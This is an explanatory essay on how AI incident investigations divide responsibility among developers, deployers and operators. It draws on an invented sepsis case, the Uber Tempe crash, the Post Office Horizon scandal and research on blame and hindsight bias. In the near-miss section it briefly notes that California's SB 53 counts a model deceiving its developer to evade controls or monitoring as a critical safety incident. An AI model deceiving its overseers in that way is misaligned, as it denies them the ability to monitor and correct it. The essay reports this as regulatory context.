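# How AI incident investigations should assign responsibility across developers, deployers and operators

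## What is an AI incident investigation, and who are the developer, deployer and operator?

An AI incident investigation is an inquiry into an event in which an AI system caused harm, or nearly did. Investigators reconstruct what happened, identify the conditions and decisions that contributed to it, and say who should change what. Companies investigate their own systems, regulators investigate under statute, and courts examine many of the same facts for their own purposes. Much of the method comes from aviation and medicine, where people have argued for decades about how far an inquiry should look beyond the pilot or nurse who was there when things went wrong.

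An invented case shows who is usually involved. A software company sells hospitals a tool that uses patients' electronic records to score their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company trained the tool on records in which staff had entered pulse, temperature and blood pressure every hour. In testing, its engineers found that scores became unreliable when readings were more than an hour old, and they put a warning on page 40 of the manual. One hospital buys the tool, but nobody there reads the warning. Its staff enter readings every four hours, under a rule that managers adopted years earlier to cut paperwork. To meet a savings target, the hospital also drops one of the three night nurses on a ward, reasoning that the software will monitor the patients. At three in the morning, a nurse with sixteen patients sees a "low risk" score and puts off a bedside check.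 The score is based on readings nearly four hours old, but the screen does not show their age. By the time the nurse reaches the bed, the patient has sepsis, and later loses both kidneys.

The software company is the developer, the organisation that builds or trains the system. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use and decides its setting, staffing and rules. The nurse is the operator, the person who runs, supervises or acts on the system at the time. In a self-driving car, the operator would be the safety driver, and in a data centre, the on-call engineer. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* instead calls the developer a "provider" and uses "operator" for providers, deployers, importers and other businesses in the supply chain. Its definition of "operator" doesn't cover a nurse working under the hospital's authority.

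Developers and deployers control different things. The US telecommunications agency NTIA reasoned in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) that developers make the critical early decisions and know things about the system that nobody else does, while deployers choose the context, which does much to determine the system's actual effects. A deployer can also become a developer, as when a hospital retrains the sepsis model on its own patients. One organisation can hold all three roles, as when an AI laboratory tests its own unreleased model on its own servers while one of its engineers watches. No contract or manual then separates the roles, so an investigator has to find out who in the company trained the model, who set up the test and who was supervising it.

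### What counts as an incident, and what counts as a near miss

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Many later frameworks build on this definition. The harm can be to health, including mental health; to the running of critical infrastructure; to human rights and legally protected labour or intellectual property rights; or to property, communities or the environment. The harm to the patient's kidneys clearly qualifies, and so would a breach of copyright during training, before anyone had deployed the system.

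The EU AI Act's reporting duty applies to a narrower category, the "serious incident". This covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights. Only the last has no threshold of seriousness in its wording. The Act does not define "incident" on its own, as the European Commission (2025) acknowledged in draft guidelines. The lost kidneys would be a serious incident. If the late check had instead kept the patient in bed for two extra days, the event would still meet the OECD definition but probably not the European one.

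Suppose that a week earlier another nurse on the same ward had seen a similar low score, distrusted it, gone to the bedside and caught the infection in time. That is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, and it falls outside both definitions. Perset and Aranda put near misses under a separate heading, "AI hazard", which covers events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Transport investigators use different terms. *Investigation report terminology*, from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), generally reserves "accident" for events that do more than minor harm and "incident" for those that only could have. An air-safety investigator can therefore call a near miss an "incident" when an AI regulator would not.

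The exclusion matters because near misses offer lessons without the harm. The psychologist James Reason, whose work underlies much of modern accident investigation, called them "free lessons". Reason (2000) argued in *Human error* that without detailed analysis of such events, an organisation cannot identify the conditions that repeatedly lead to errors, or learn where the danger lies before an accident happens. The earlier night on the ward contained almost everything an investigator would need, including the stale score, the screen with no time on it and the four-hour rule. On that night, unlike the later one, a nurse's suspicion averted harm, and a good review would examine what prompted it.

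But somebody has to report such a night, and people report when they trust how the report will be handled. This is one reason safety researchers favour a "just culture", a policy of punishing recklessness but not honest errors. Software cannot fully replace human reporters. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Yan and colleagues that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents in generative AI cloud services. The human share is probably higher for near misses, because a monitor built to detect harm would miss an event that caused none.

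Some rules cover events that have harmed nobody. According to Sidhu and colleagues, California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, counts it as a "critical safety incident" when a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York has adopted the same definition. In Europe, reports on the largest general-purpose models may include data on near misses, but *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, ties those data to a serious incident that has already happened. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which compares reporting regimes, lists coverage of near misses as a separate criterion from whether a duty to report exists. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that AI still lacks a widely adopted system for collecting near misses, which mature high-risk industries routinely have.

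### Four meanings of "responsible"

People who ask who was responsible for the patient's injury may be asking who was a cause of it, who had a duty relevant to it, who deserves blame, or who is legally liable, which in a civil case usually means owing compensation. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates these four questions using a scheme from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

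Porter and colleagues' test for causing is deliberately easy to pass. An actor need only be *a* cause, meaning a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. The company's design, the hospital's staffing, the nurse's delay and the software all pass. Causing is the only kind of responsibility they assign to machines, since no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person and, on their account, it cannot be a moral agent because it cannot choose to act otherwise.

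Duties are separate from causes, because a person can neglect a duty without causing anything. The nurse had a duty to check patients, the hospital to staff the ward safely, and the company to tell users about limits it knew of. If the hospital's safety officer had skipped a monthly review that would have found nothing, the officer would have failed in a duty without contributing to the injury. Porter and colleagues add that organisations can assign duties badly. A duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Prompt bedside checks on sixteen patients may well not be achievable.

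Blame requires three things besides cause and duty: the person must have been able, in practice, to choose otherwise, been able to foresee the consequences, and fallen short of a standard of care that others could fairly expect. The nurse could not see how old the readings were, which removes most of the case for blaming the nurse. The engineers did know. Whoever decided to put the warning on page 40 of the manual instead of on the screen has more to explain than the nurse, and so do the managers who cut a post because of software whose manual they had not read.

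The duty to pay compensation can fall on yet another party. In common-law countries, a negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, harm caused by the breach, and harm of the kind the duty was meant to prevent. But employers are also liable for their employees' wrongs. If a court found the nurse negligent, the hospital would normally pay, even if its managers had done nothing wrong. *What's my role?* (2024), on responsibility for safety-critical AI, notes more generally that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally.

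NHS England advises investigators of patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because of its association with blame and liability. Porter and colleagues, who quote this guidance, reply that causing something is necessary for being to blame for it but never sufficient, so the worry should not prevent causal analysis. Their logic is right, but whether a frightened nurse reading a report will draw the same distinction is an empirical question, and NHS England may know its readers better.

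### Who investigates, and to what standard

Several inquiries may look into the same night on the ward. They differ in their purpose, the certainty they require, and what they produce.

| Inquiry | Purpose | Standard of proof | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation | Prevent a recurrence | Each body sets its own; the ATSB requires more than 66% likelihood | Report with findings and safety recommendations |
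| Company's own review | Fix the system, and often protect the company | No fixed standard | Internal report and list of actions, sometimes a public summary |
| Regulator's inquiry | Establish whether a company met its legal obligations | Depends on the statute | Orders, fines, or a decision to take no action |
| Civil case | Decide who owes compensation | More likely than not (over 50%) | Judgment or settlement |
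| Criminal case | Decide guilt | Beyond reasonable doubt | Verdict and sentence |

A regulator often learns of an event from the company itself. For instance, Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities.

*Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations*, a 2008 ATSB report by Michael Walker and Kym Bills, sets out the practical consequences of the differences in standard of proof. The bureau calls something a contributing factor if, without it, the event would probably not have happened, the harm would probably have been smaller, or another contributing factor would probably not have existed. The last condition lets investigators work backwards one link at a time. Courts generally ask instead how each factor relates to the final event.

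Made-up numbers for the sepsis case show how much the results of the two approaches can differ. Suppose investigators put the likelihood of each of three links at 70%: that a prompt check would have saved the kidneys, that a third nurse would have led to a prompt check, and that the hospital would have kept the third nurse without the savings target. Every link clears the bureau's 66% threshold, so the report lists the savings target as a contributing factor. But if the target acted only through that chain, the likelihood that removing it would have prevented the injury is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, and a civil claim based on the target alone would fail. For links close to the event, the bureau's standard is stricter than the civil court's. If the first figure had been 60%, a civil court could have found that the nurse's delay caused the injury, but the bureau would not have called the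 delay a contributing factor.

Naming a budget decision in a safety report does not establish that anyone is liable for it, and the decision may still have contributed to the harm even if a court clears the managers. The bureau regards its distance from legal proceedings as an advantage because people are then less likely to read its findings as verdicts.

### The sharp end, the blunt end and latent conditions

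Safety researchers call the people in direct contact with the hazard the "sharp end" and those whose earlier decisions shaped the work the "blunt end". In early thinking about patient safety, the blunt end was mainly the hospital's own policies and processes, according to a chapter in *Advances in Patient Safety* (2008), edited by Henriksen, Battles, Keyes and colleagues. The term later expanded to include regulators, insurers, economic policymakers and technology suppliers. The sepsis tool's developer is therefore part of the ward's blunt end, even though it is a separate company.

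Decisions at the blunt end create what Reason called latent conditions, weaknesses that do no harm until they combine with other events. He said they can make errors more likely at the workplace through time pressure, understaffing or fatigue, as with the missing nurse. They can also leave lasting gaps in the defences, such as the stale score or alarms that nobody can trust. Latent conditions can be found and fixed before anyone gets hurt, whereas the exact form of a slip at the bedside is hard to predict.

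Reason first used the term latent *errors*. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) recounts that he changed it on the advice of the nuclear engineer John Wreathall, because a decision can create a weakness without being a mistake. The four-hour rule fits that description. It was a sensible economy when managers adopted it, years before the hospital had software that depended on more recent readings.

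### Stopping too early, or going too far

A review of the sepsis case could correctly find that the nurse failed to check the patient and stop there, as many reviews do. Reason observed that people who think of error as a personal failing often look no further once they have found the last unsafe act, and that separating the act from the institution suits managers and is legally convenient. But then nothing else changes, and *Why Do Errors Happen?*, a chapter of the US Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human*, warns that the same error is likely to recur. The next nurse on this ward would still have stale scores and sixteen patients.

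Investigators can also look too far back for causes. Reason was among the first to say so, writing in 1997 that the pendulum "may have swung too far" towards contributions remote in time and place from the accident. Larouzee and Le Coze also quote a later criticism, by Young and colleagues, that investigations in Reason's style can become a "witch-hunt for the latent offenders" when the main factor was an ordinary human error. The ATSB has a reasonable reply to this worry about evidence. Its investigators look upstream because they expect the largest safety gains there, but every suspected factor must pass tests of existence, influence and importance before it becomes a finding.

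Those tests do not settle who has to answer for a factor once investigators have established it. If the four-hour rule was sensible, the manual did carry a warning, the savings target came from a ministry and the nurse was overstretched, each party can point to another, and a thorough report may end with nobody obliged to explain anything. Porter and colleagues describe companies that use the complexity of an AI system to avoid responsibility in much this way. When investigators write "condition" instead of "error", they can name a manager's decision without accusing the manager, but the manager can then more easily treat the finding as nobody's fault. Fair treatment of the nurse should not depend on excusing the hospital and the software company. The difficulty for any review is to examine those organisations' decisions while keeping somebody answerable for them.

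## Why does blame so often fall on the person closest to the accident?

When people want somebody to answer for an accident, the easiest person to find is the operator, like the nurse in the sepsis case. Automation makes the problem worse because it leaves a human formally in charge of something a machine mostly controls.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave this pattern its usual name in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which compares the operator of an automated system to the crumple zone of a car, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had only limited power to prevent. Blaming that person protects the technology and the people who built it.

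She argues that automation takes over most of the control while the rules about responsibility stay the same. US aviation regulations have for decades made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot handles. The pilot gets control back when the autopilot can no longer cope with the situation, and research on human performance has found that people manage such handovers badly. Their attention drifts while the machine is working, and their skills fade. Nobody certifies how the pilot and the autopilot perform together. Regulators treat the autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, the failure is officially the pilot's alone.

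Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people, is her clearest example. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The nose eventually rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. The French investigators reported the pilots' basic error alongside findings on training and cockpit feedback, but American news reports led with the pilots.

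Elish doesn't think the person closest to the accident gets blamed every time. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't have seen the fault, and months of inquiry had already implicated the manufacturer by the time the story became public. She expects crumple zones to form mainly in the first days after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has studied the machine. Her cases are illustrations, so they don't show how common the pattern is. She also wrote about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

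### The death in Tempe

Elish opened her paper with a crash that investigators were still examining. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was travelling at about 45 mph through Tempe, Arizona, with safety driver Rafaela Vasquez behind the wheel. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had developed the system and was running the test, so it was both developer and deployer.

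The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data and cameras. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
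| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
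| 0.02 | Disengages when the driver takes over | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The system detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the car hit her but never predicted that she was crossing the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no movement from which to predict her path. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to expect them.

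Uber's engineers built in the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard or the driver time to take over, but the driver got no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

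Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. Both companies said the two sets of radars might interfere with each other, and that the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking active. In the simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, the car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and left Volvo's braking on.

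Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record what the system did. After installing a tablet that made recording easier, it gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed each driver, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. From the footage they did watch between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 drivers who had broken the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. It had no safety division, and its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager.

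The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing factors at Uber: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It traced all three to a poor safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

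The board says it doesn't assign blame, but a reader who stops after the first sentence of its finding will blame only the driver. The board's evidence doesn't obviously support holding her more responsible than Uber. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. In Uber's simulation of its later software, the car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and also avoided the crash. The crash happened only because both the driver and the earlier software failed. The board's six recommendations, which went to federal and state authorities, an association of motor vehicle administrators, and Uber, are a better guide to what it thought needed changing.

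### Why the prosecution reached only the driver

Within days of the crash, the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. The police later called the crash "entirely avoidable" (Insurance Journal, 2019).

The local county attorney's office had previously worked with Uber, so an outside prosecutor decided whether to charge the company. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and sent the case back, recommending more investigation of the driver. The office gave no further reasons for its finding, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019).

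Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). If she completed probation, the court could reduce the felony to a misdemeanour. Uber had quickly paid compensation in a settlement with Herzberg's family, while Vasquez was left with a criminal record.

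The NTSB was trying to prevent another crash, which required the company and the regulators to change, while the prosecutors had to match a particular defendant's conduct to an offence. The evidence against the driver was unusually good: video of her eyes, streaming records from her phone, a company rule against using it, and an Arizona statute against watching video while driving. Uber had far fewer rules to break. The NTSB found that switching off the Volvo's emergency braking violated no federal safety standard, and that Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving tests. Weak regulation contributed to the crash and may also have made the company harder to charge.

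That is an inference, since the prosecutor never explained the decision. The letter clearing Uber also came more than eight months before the board adopted its final report, which contained detailed findings on staffing and supervision. Those findings might not have changed the decision, because a bad safety culture is not in itself a crime.

### What the driver did wrong

Vasquez deserved some of the blame. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole 39 minutes on public roads. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the last three minutes. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that she had been using the system's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no such use. Elish, writing before the final report, had treated that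 explanation as still possible.

Vasquez therefore fits the term "moral crumple zone" rather poorly. Although she had no control over the software, she had considerable control over whether Herzberg died. She also appears to meet Porter and colleagues' three conditions for blame: she could have put the phone away, she could foresee the danger, and she fell far below the standard fairly expected of someone paid to watch the road.

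But the same evidence counts against Uber. The NTSB called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and people learn that they needn't watch a system that nearly always works. A company that keeps catching drivers on their phones has to plan for it to happen again. Over the same months, Uber removed the second person from the car and continued to neglect the camera footage. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a concurring statement that the company had dropped the second person because "everything was going so well", which he also called automation complacency.

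The strongest complaint about Tempe is about how Uber was treated, and it would stand even if Vasquez deserved her probation. A review that looked no further than her phone use would fail in the same way as one that looked no further than the nurse. It would leave the next driver with the same software, the same disabled emergency braking and a camera that nobody checked.

### When the operator had done nothing wrong

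The British Post Office scandal involved accounting software, not AI, but it shows how much harm misplaced trust in a machine can do. From 1999 the Post Office installed Fujitsu's Horizon system in its branches. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office demanded the money from its sub-postmasters, the mostly self-employed people who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office itself brought about 700 of those prosecutions.

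English law made the accusations hard to resist. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that section in 1999, just as the Post Office was installing Horizon in its branches. Courts then presumed that a computer was reliable unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. A sub-postmaster could say the figures were wrong, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs that might have proved it.

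In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of convictions. The first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, deals mainly with the harm people suffered and their compensation. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the early version of Horizon could make errors, while the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". At least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

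The Tempe car logged its errors to fractions of a second, and investigators obtained the log. The sub-postmasters had no comparable record. Without one, it can be hard to tell a careless operator from a blameless one, because both say the machine failed.

### Do people really blame the human more?

Experimental evidence on this is mixed. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked participants to judge hypothetical cases in which a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers shared control of the car, and each could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made errors, the machine's share of the blame fell. The researchers warned that the public might under-react to faulty automation, and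 that juries might therefore be a poor way to set safety standards for such cars.

Tempe was a case of just that kind. The software failed to recognise a pedestrian, and the driver failed to look.

In other experiments, however, people blamed the automated car or its maker more than a human driver. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), by Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado, compared automated cars with human drivers who made mistakes in the same situations. Participants took the difficulty of the situation into account but still blamed the automated cars more. In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments, with about 5,000 participants in total, on accidents in which the automated car was not at fault. Participants still held its maker more liable than a human driver, or the maker of an ordinary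 car, in the same position. The automated car stood out, so participants more readily imagined what it might have done differently.

These results are compatible. Franklin's and De Freitas's participants judged a machine driving alone against a human driving alone, while Awad's judged a human and a machine in the same car. People may readily blame a machine, or the company behind it, unless a human at the controls also made a mistake. If so, adding a human supervisor could reduce the blame placed on the developer even when the supervisor adds little safety. None of the three papers tested this explanation directly, and their participants read short invented stories. An investigator with months of evidence may judge differently, although knowing the outcome can distort an expert's judgement too.

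### What happens when the company is known

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined whether companies answer for their AI systems more often when their involvement is publicly known. They used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures drawn mostly from news reports. They sorted all 962 incidents recorded by March 2025, which had 4,743 associated reports, by whether the developer and deployer were known and by who had been harmed. They then studied closely the 48 incidents for which the database's editors had tagged at least one report as a response.

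Incidents involving an identifiable company did not reliably get a response. The developer and the deployer were the same known organisation, often a large technology company, in almost 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with a response. Incidents in which neither party was known, most of them involving deepfakes, were about three times as common among those with a response as in the database as a whole.

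The second comparison is weaker than it sounds because, when nobody knew who had made a deepfake, the "response" came from parents, police or legislators. It showed public pressure rather than the culprit accepting responsibility. The first comparison rests on small numbers, with about 16 incidents when about 22 would be expected, and chance could explain the gap. The researchers stress that the database reflects what English-language media cover and what a few prolific volunteers submit.

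Of the 163 reports tagged as responses, only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. Others were comments that journalists or regulators had extracted, in which companies often blamed a third party or the user. In one case, a sepsis-prediction tool made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, and the developer's spokesperson replied that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. Richards and colleagues found that even in the five official statements, companies promised to learn from the incident without explaining what they had learned.

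### Answering for the machine every day

Workers can end up answering for an AI system long before an accident. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people in the United States who used AI systems at work, six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. They asked who made the important decision, who could challenge it, and who had to explain it to others.

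The doctors still made the final decision, so their responsibility matched their authority. In the management group, a system set the shifts or recommended a choice, and people who departed from it had to justify doing so. Responsibility matched authority least in finance, where the software approved or refused loans and bank staff had to explain the result to customers without knowing the reasons. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," said one banker. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical bills or natural disasters. They thought the software had missed what mattered in these cases, but they had few ways to add that context or change the result.

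Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry: workers remain accountable for outcomes after the power to decide has moved to the machine. It is close to Elish's mismatch, but in everyday work. The evidence is thin, because only the five finance workers clearly had to explain decisions they hadn't made, and the researchers didn't interview the managers who bought the systems or the developers who built them. The study also covers awkward conversations with customers, not accidents, so it can't show who would take the blame for a serious failure.

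*The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), a blog post by SmarterArticles, describes a July 2026 *Harvard Business Review* article based on several years of fieldwork in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. In that article, Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić also found that employers expected workers to defend AI decisions the workers had not made.

Some current management advice could make this worse. According to SmarterArticles, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group advised companies in a September 2026 report to name an accountable human for every decision an AI agent makes. They also said that responsibility should reach the developer and the company using the agent. The blog raises the concern that companies will find the first instruction much easier to follow than the second. A bank like the ones in the interviews could well name the customer-facing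 employee, even though that employee can't approve the loan.

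## How does knowing the outcome distort judgement of the people involved?

Investigators know how an accident ended, but the people involved did not know this when they acted. This difference causes two errors. The first is hindsight bias, the tendency, after learning an outcome, to think it was more foreseeable than it was. Suppose the information the nurse in the sepsis case had at three in the morning implied a 2% risk of infection. A reviewer who has read about the lost kidneys looks at the same information and feels that anyone would have put the risk at 20%.

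Outcome bias means judging a decision more harshly because it turned out badly. A reviewer may accept the 2% figure, and agree that nurses routinely postpone checks at that level of risk, yet still mark the nurse down for a decision that would have drawn no complaint if the patient had woken up well. Correcting the reviewer's risk estimate would not remove this bias, because the estimate was already right.

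### What the experiments found

In an experiment reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a 150-word passage about an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and asked how likely each of four endings had been. Some students read only the passage. Others also read a sentence giving the "true" ending, which was false for three of the four groups. On average, students given no ending put the chance of a British victory at 34%, while those told the British had won put it at 57%. Students given no ending put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 21%, while those told the Gurkhas had won put it at 38%. Across all the events, learning an ending raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

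Fischhoff then asked 80 students to answer as they would have done without knowing the ending. Knowing it still added 9.2 points. When he asked another 94 to guess the answers of students who hadn't known the ending, it added 8.7 points. An investigator's task is much the same as that last group's, because both must work out what somebody else could have foreseen.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, isolated outcome bias by telling participants the odds. In one case, a physician decides on a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and lengthen his life expectancy by five years, but kills 8% of patients. Twenty undergraduates rated the decision on a scale from −3, "incorrect and inexcusable", to +3, "clearly correct". The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The researchers asked the last eight participants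 whether outcomes should count in such ratings. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated successes higher.

Knowing the outcome also distorts the judgement of professional reviewers. APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* describes how researchers running a large American study of claims against anaesthetists began to worry about bias in their own reviewers. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases in which a patient had been injured and wrote a second version of each that changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They sent the cases to 112 practising anaesthetists, who didn't know the purpose of the study. The share of ratings of "appropriate" care fell by 31 percentage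 points when a temporary injury was made permanent and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was made temporary. The severity of the injury made a significant difference in 15 of the 21 pairs. Either bias could have produced this result, because the reviewers, unlike Baron and Hershey's students, had to judge the risk for themselves.

Knowing the outcome also distorts judgements of decisions about money and staffing. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) asked 76 students about a city deciding whether to pay a drawbridge operator through the winter, when no boats passed. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage, so the expense was justified only if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10%. One group heard the evidence as a planning committee, before the decision. The others heard nearly the same evidence as jurors,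 after the city had chosen not to hire an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. Only 24% of the committee members wanted to hire the operator, but 57% of the jurors held the city liable for not hiring one.

With so few participants, the true gap could be roughly 10 to 55 points. The setting might also explain part of the gap, since people may go to a trial expecting to find fault. Even so, most of the jurors condemned a choice that three quarters of the committee would have made.

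### How big is the effect?

The average effect of hindsight is smaller than these experiments suggest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found a *d* of 0.39, where *d* is the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. The two results roughly agree, because a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35. At a *d* of 0.39, someone who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than someone who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Guilbault and colleagues also found smaller effects for real events and case histories, which are what investigations examine, than for general-knowledge questions.

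Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) found an effect size (*d*) of 0.60 among 890 people, according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. But *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who didn't. Its pooled comparisons gave a *d* of only 0.12. *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?* (Blank, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) studied scientists' poster presentations and concluded that researchers had overestimated how general the bias is, according to a passage quoted on Mark Rubin's blog.

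The evidence for outcome bias looks stronger. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. They found effect sizes between 0.77 and 1.1, and 0.64 even among people who said that outcomes shouldn't count. Knowing the ending also changed participants' views on whether other people would have made the same choice. This is a problem for the "substitution test", in which reviewers make that same judgement.

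A modest bias can change many verdicts when the verdicts depend on a threshold. In the drawbridge experiment, the most popular estimates of the flood risk were 5% and 15%, on either side of the 10% threshold, so moving from one to the other reversed the verdict. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham calculated that hindsight might change no one's decision in some conditions and, in others, the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people. An investigator therefore can't assume that hindsight has distorted a particular judgement, but has good reason to check.

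### How the bias enters an investigation

Investigators often start from the harm and work backwards. Fischhoff compared this to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where somebody coming from the entrance could get lost. An investigator who starts from the lost kidneys sees one path back through the late check and the "low risk" score to the old readings. The nurse had sixteen patients and no way of knowing which of them would later be the subject of a report. The layout of a timeline can also mislead. A table of the Tempe crash that counts down the seconds before impact is useful for studying the software, but it arranges events around an impact that nobody in the car was expecting.

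Knowing the outcome also makes some facts stand out. Fischhoff's students rated the relevance of each fact in the Gurkha passage on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 5.8 among students who thought the British had won, 4.1 among those who thought the Gurkhas had, and 4.3 among those given no outcome. Similarly, an alert that came before an accident stands out afterwards, although it may have been one of thousands that day. Fischhoff's later chapter *Hindsight bias* credits the historian Roberta Wohlstetter with showing how people blamed the naval commander at Pearl Harbor for missing signals that were buried in noise.

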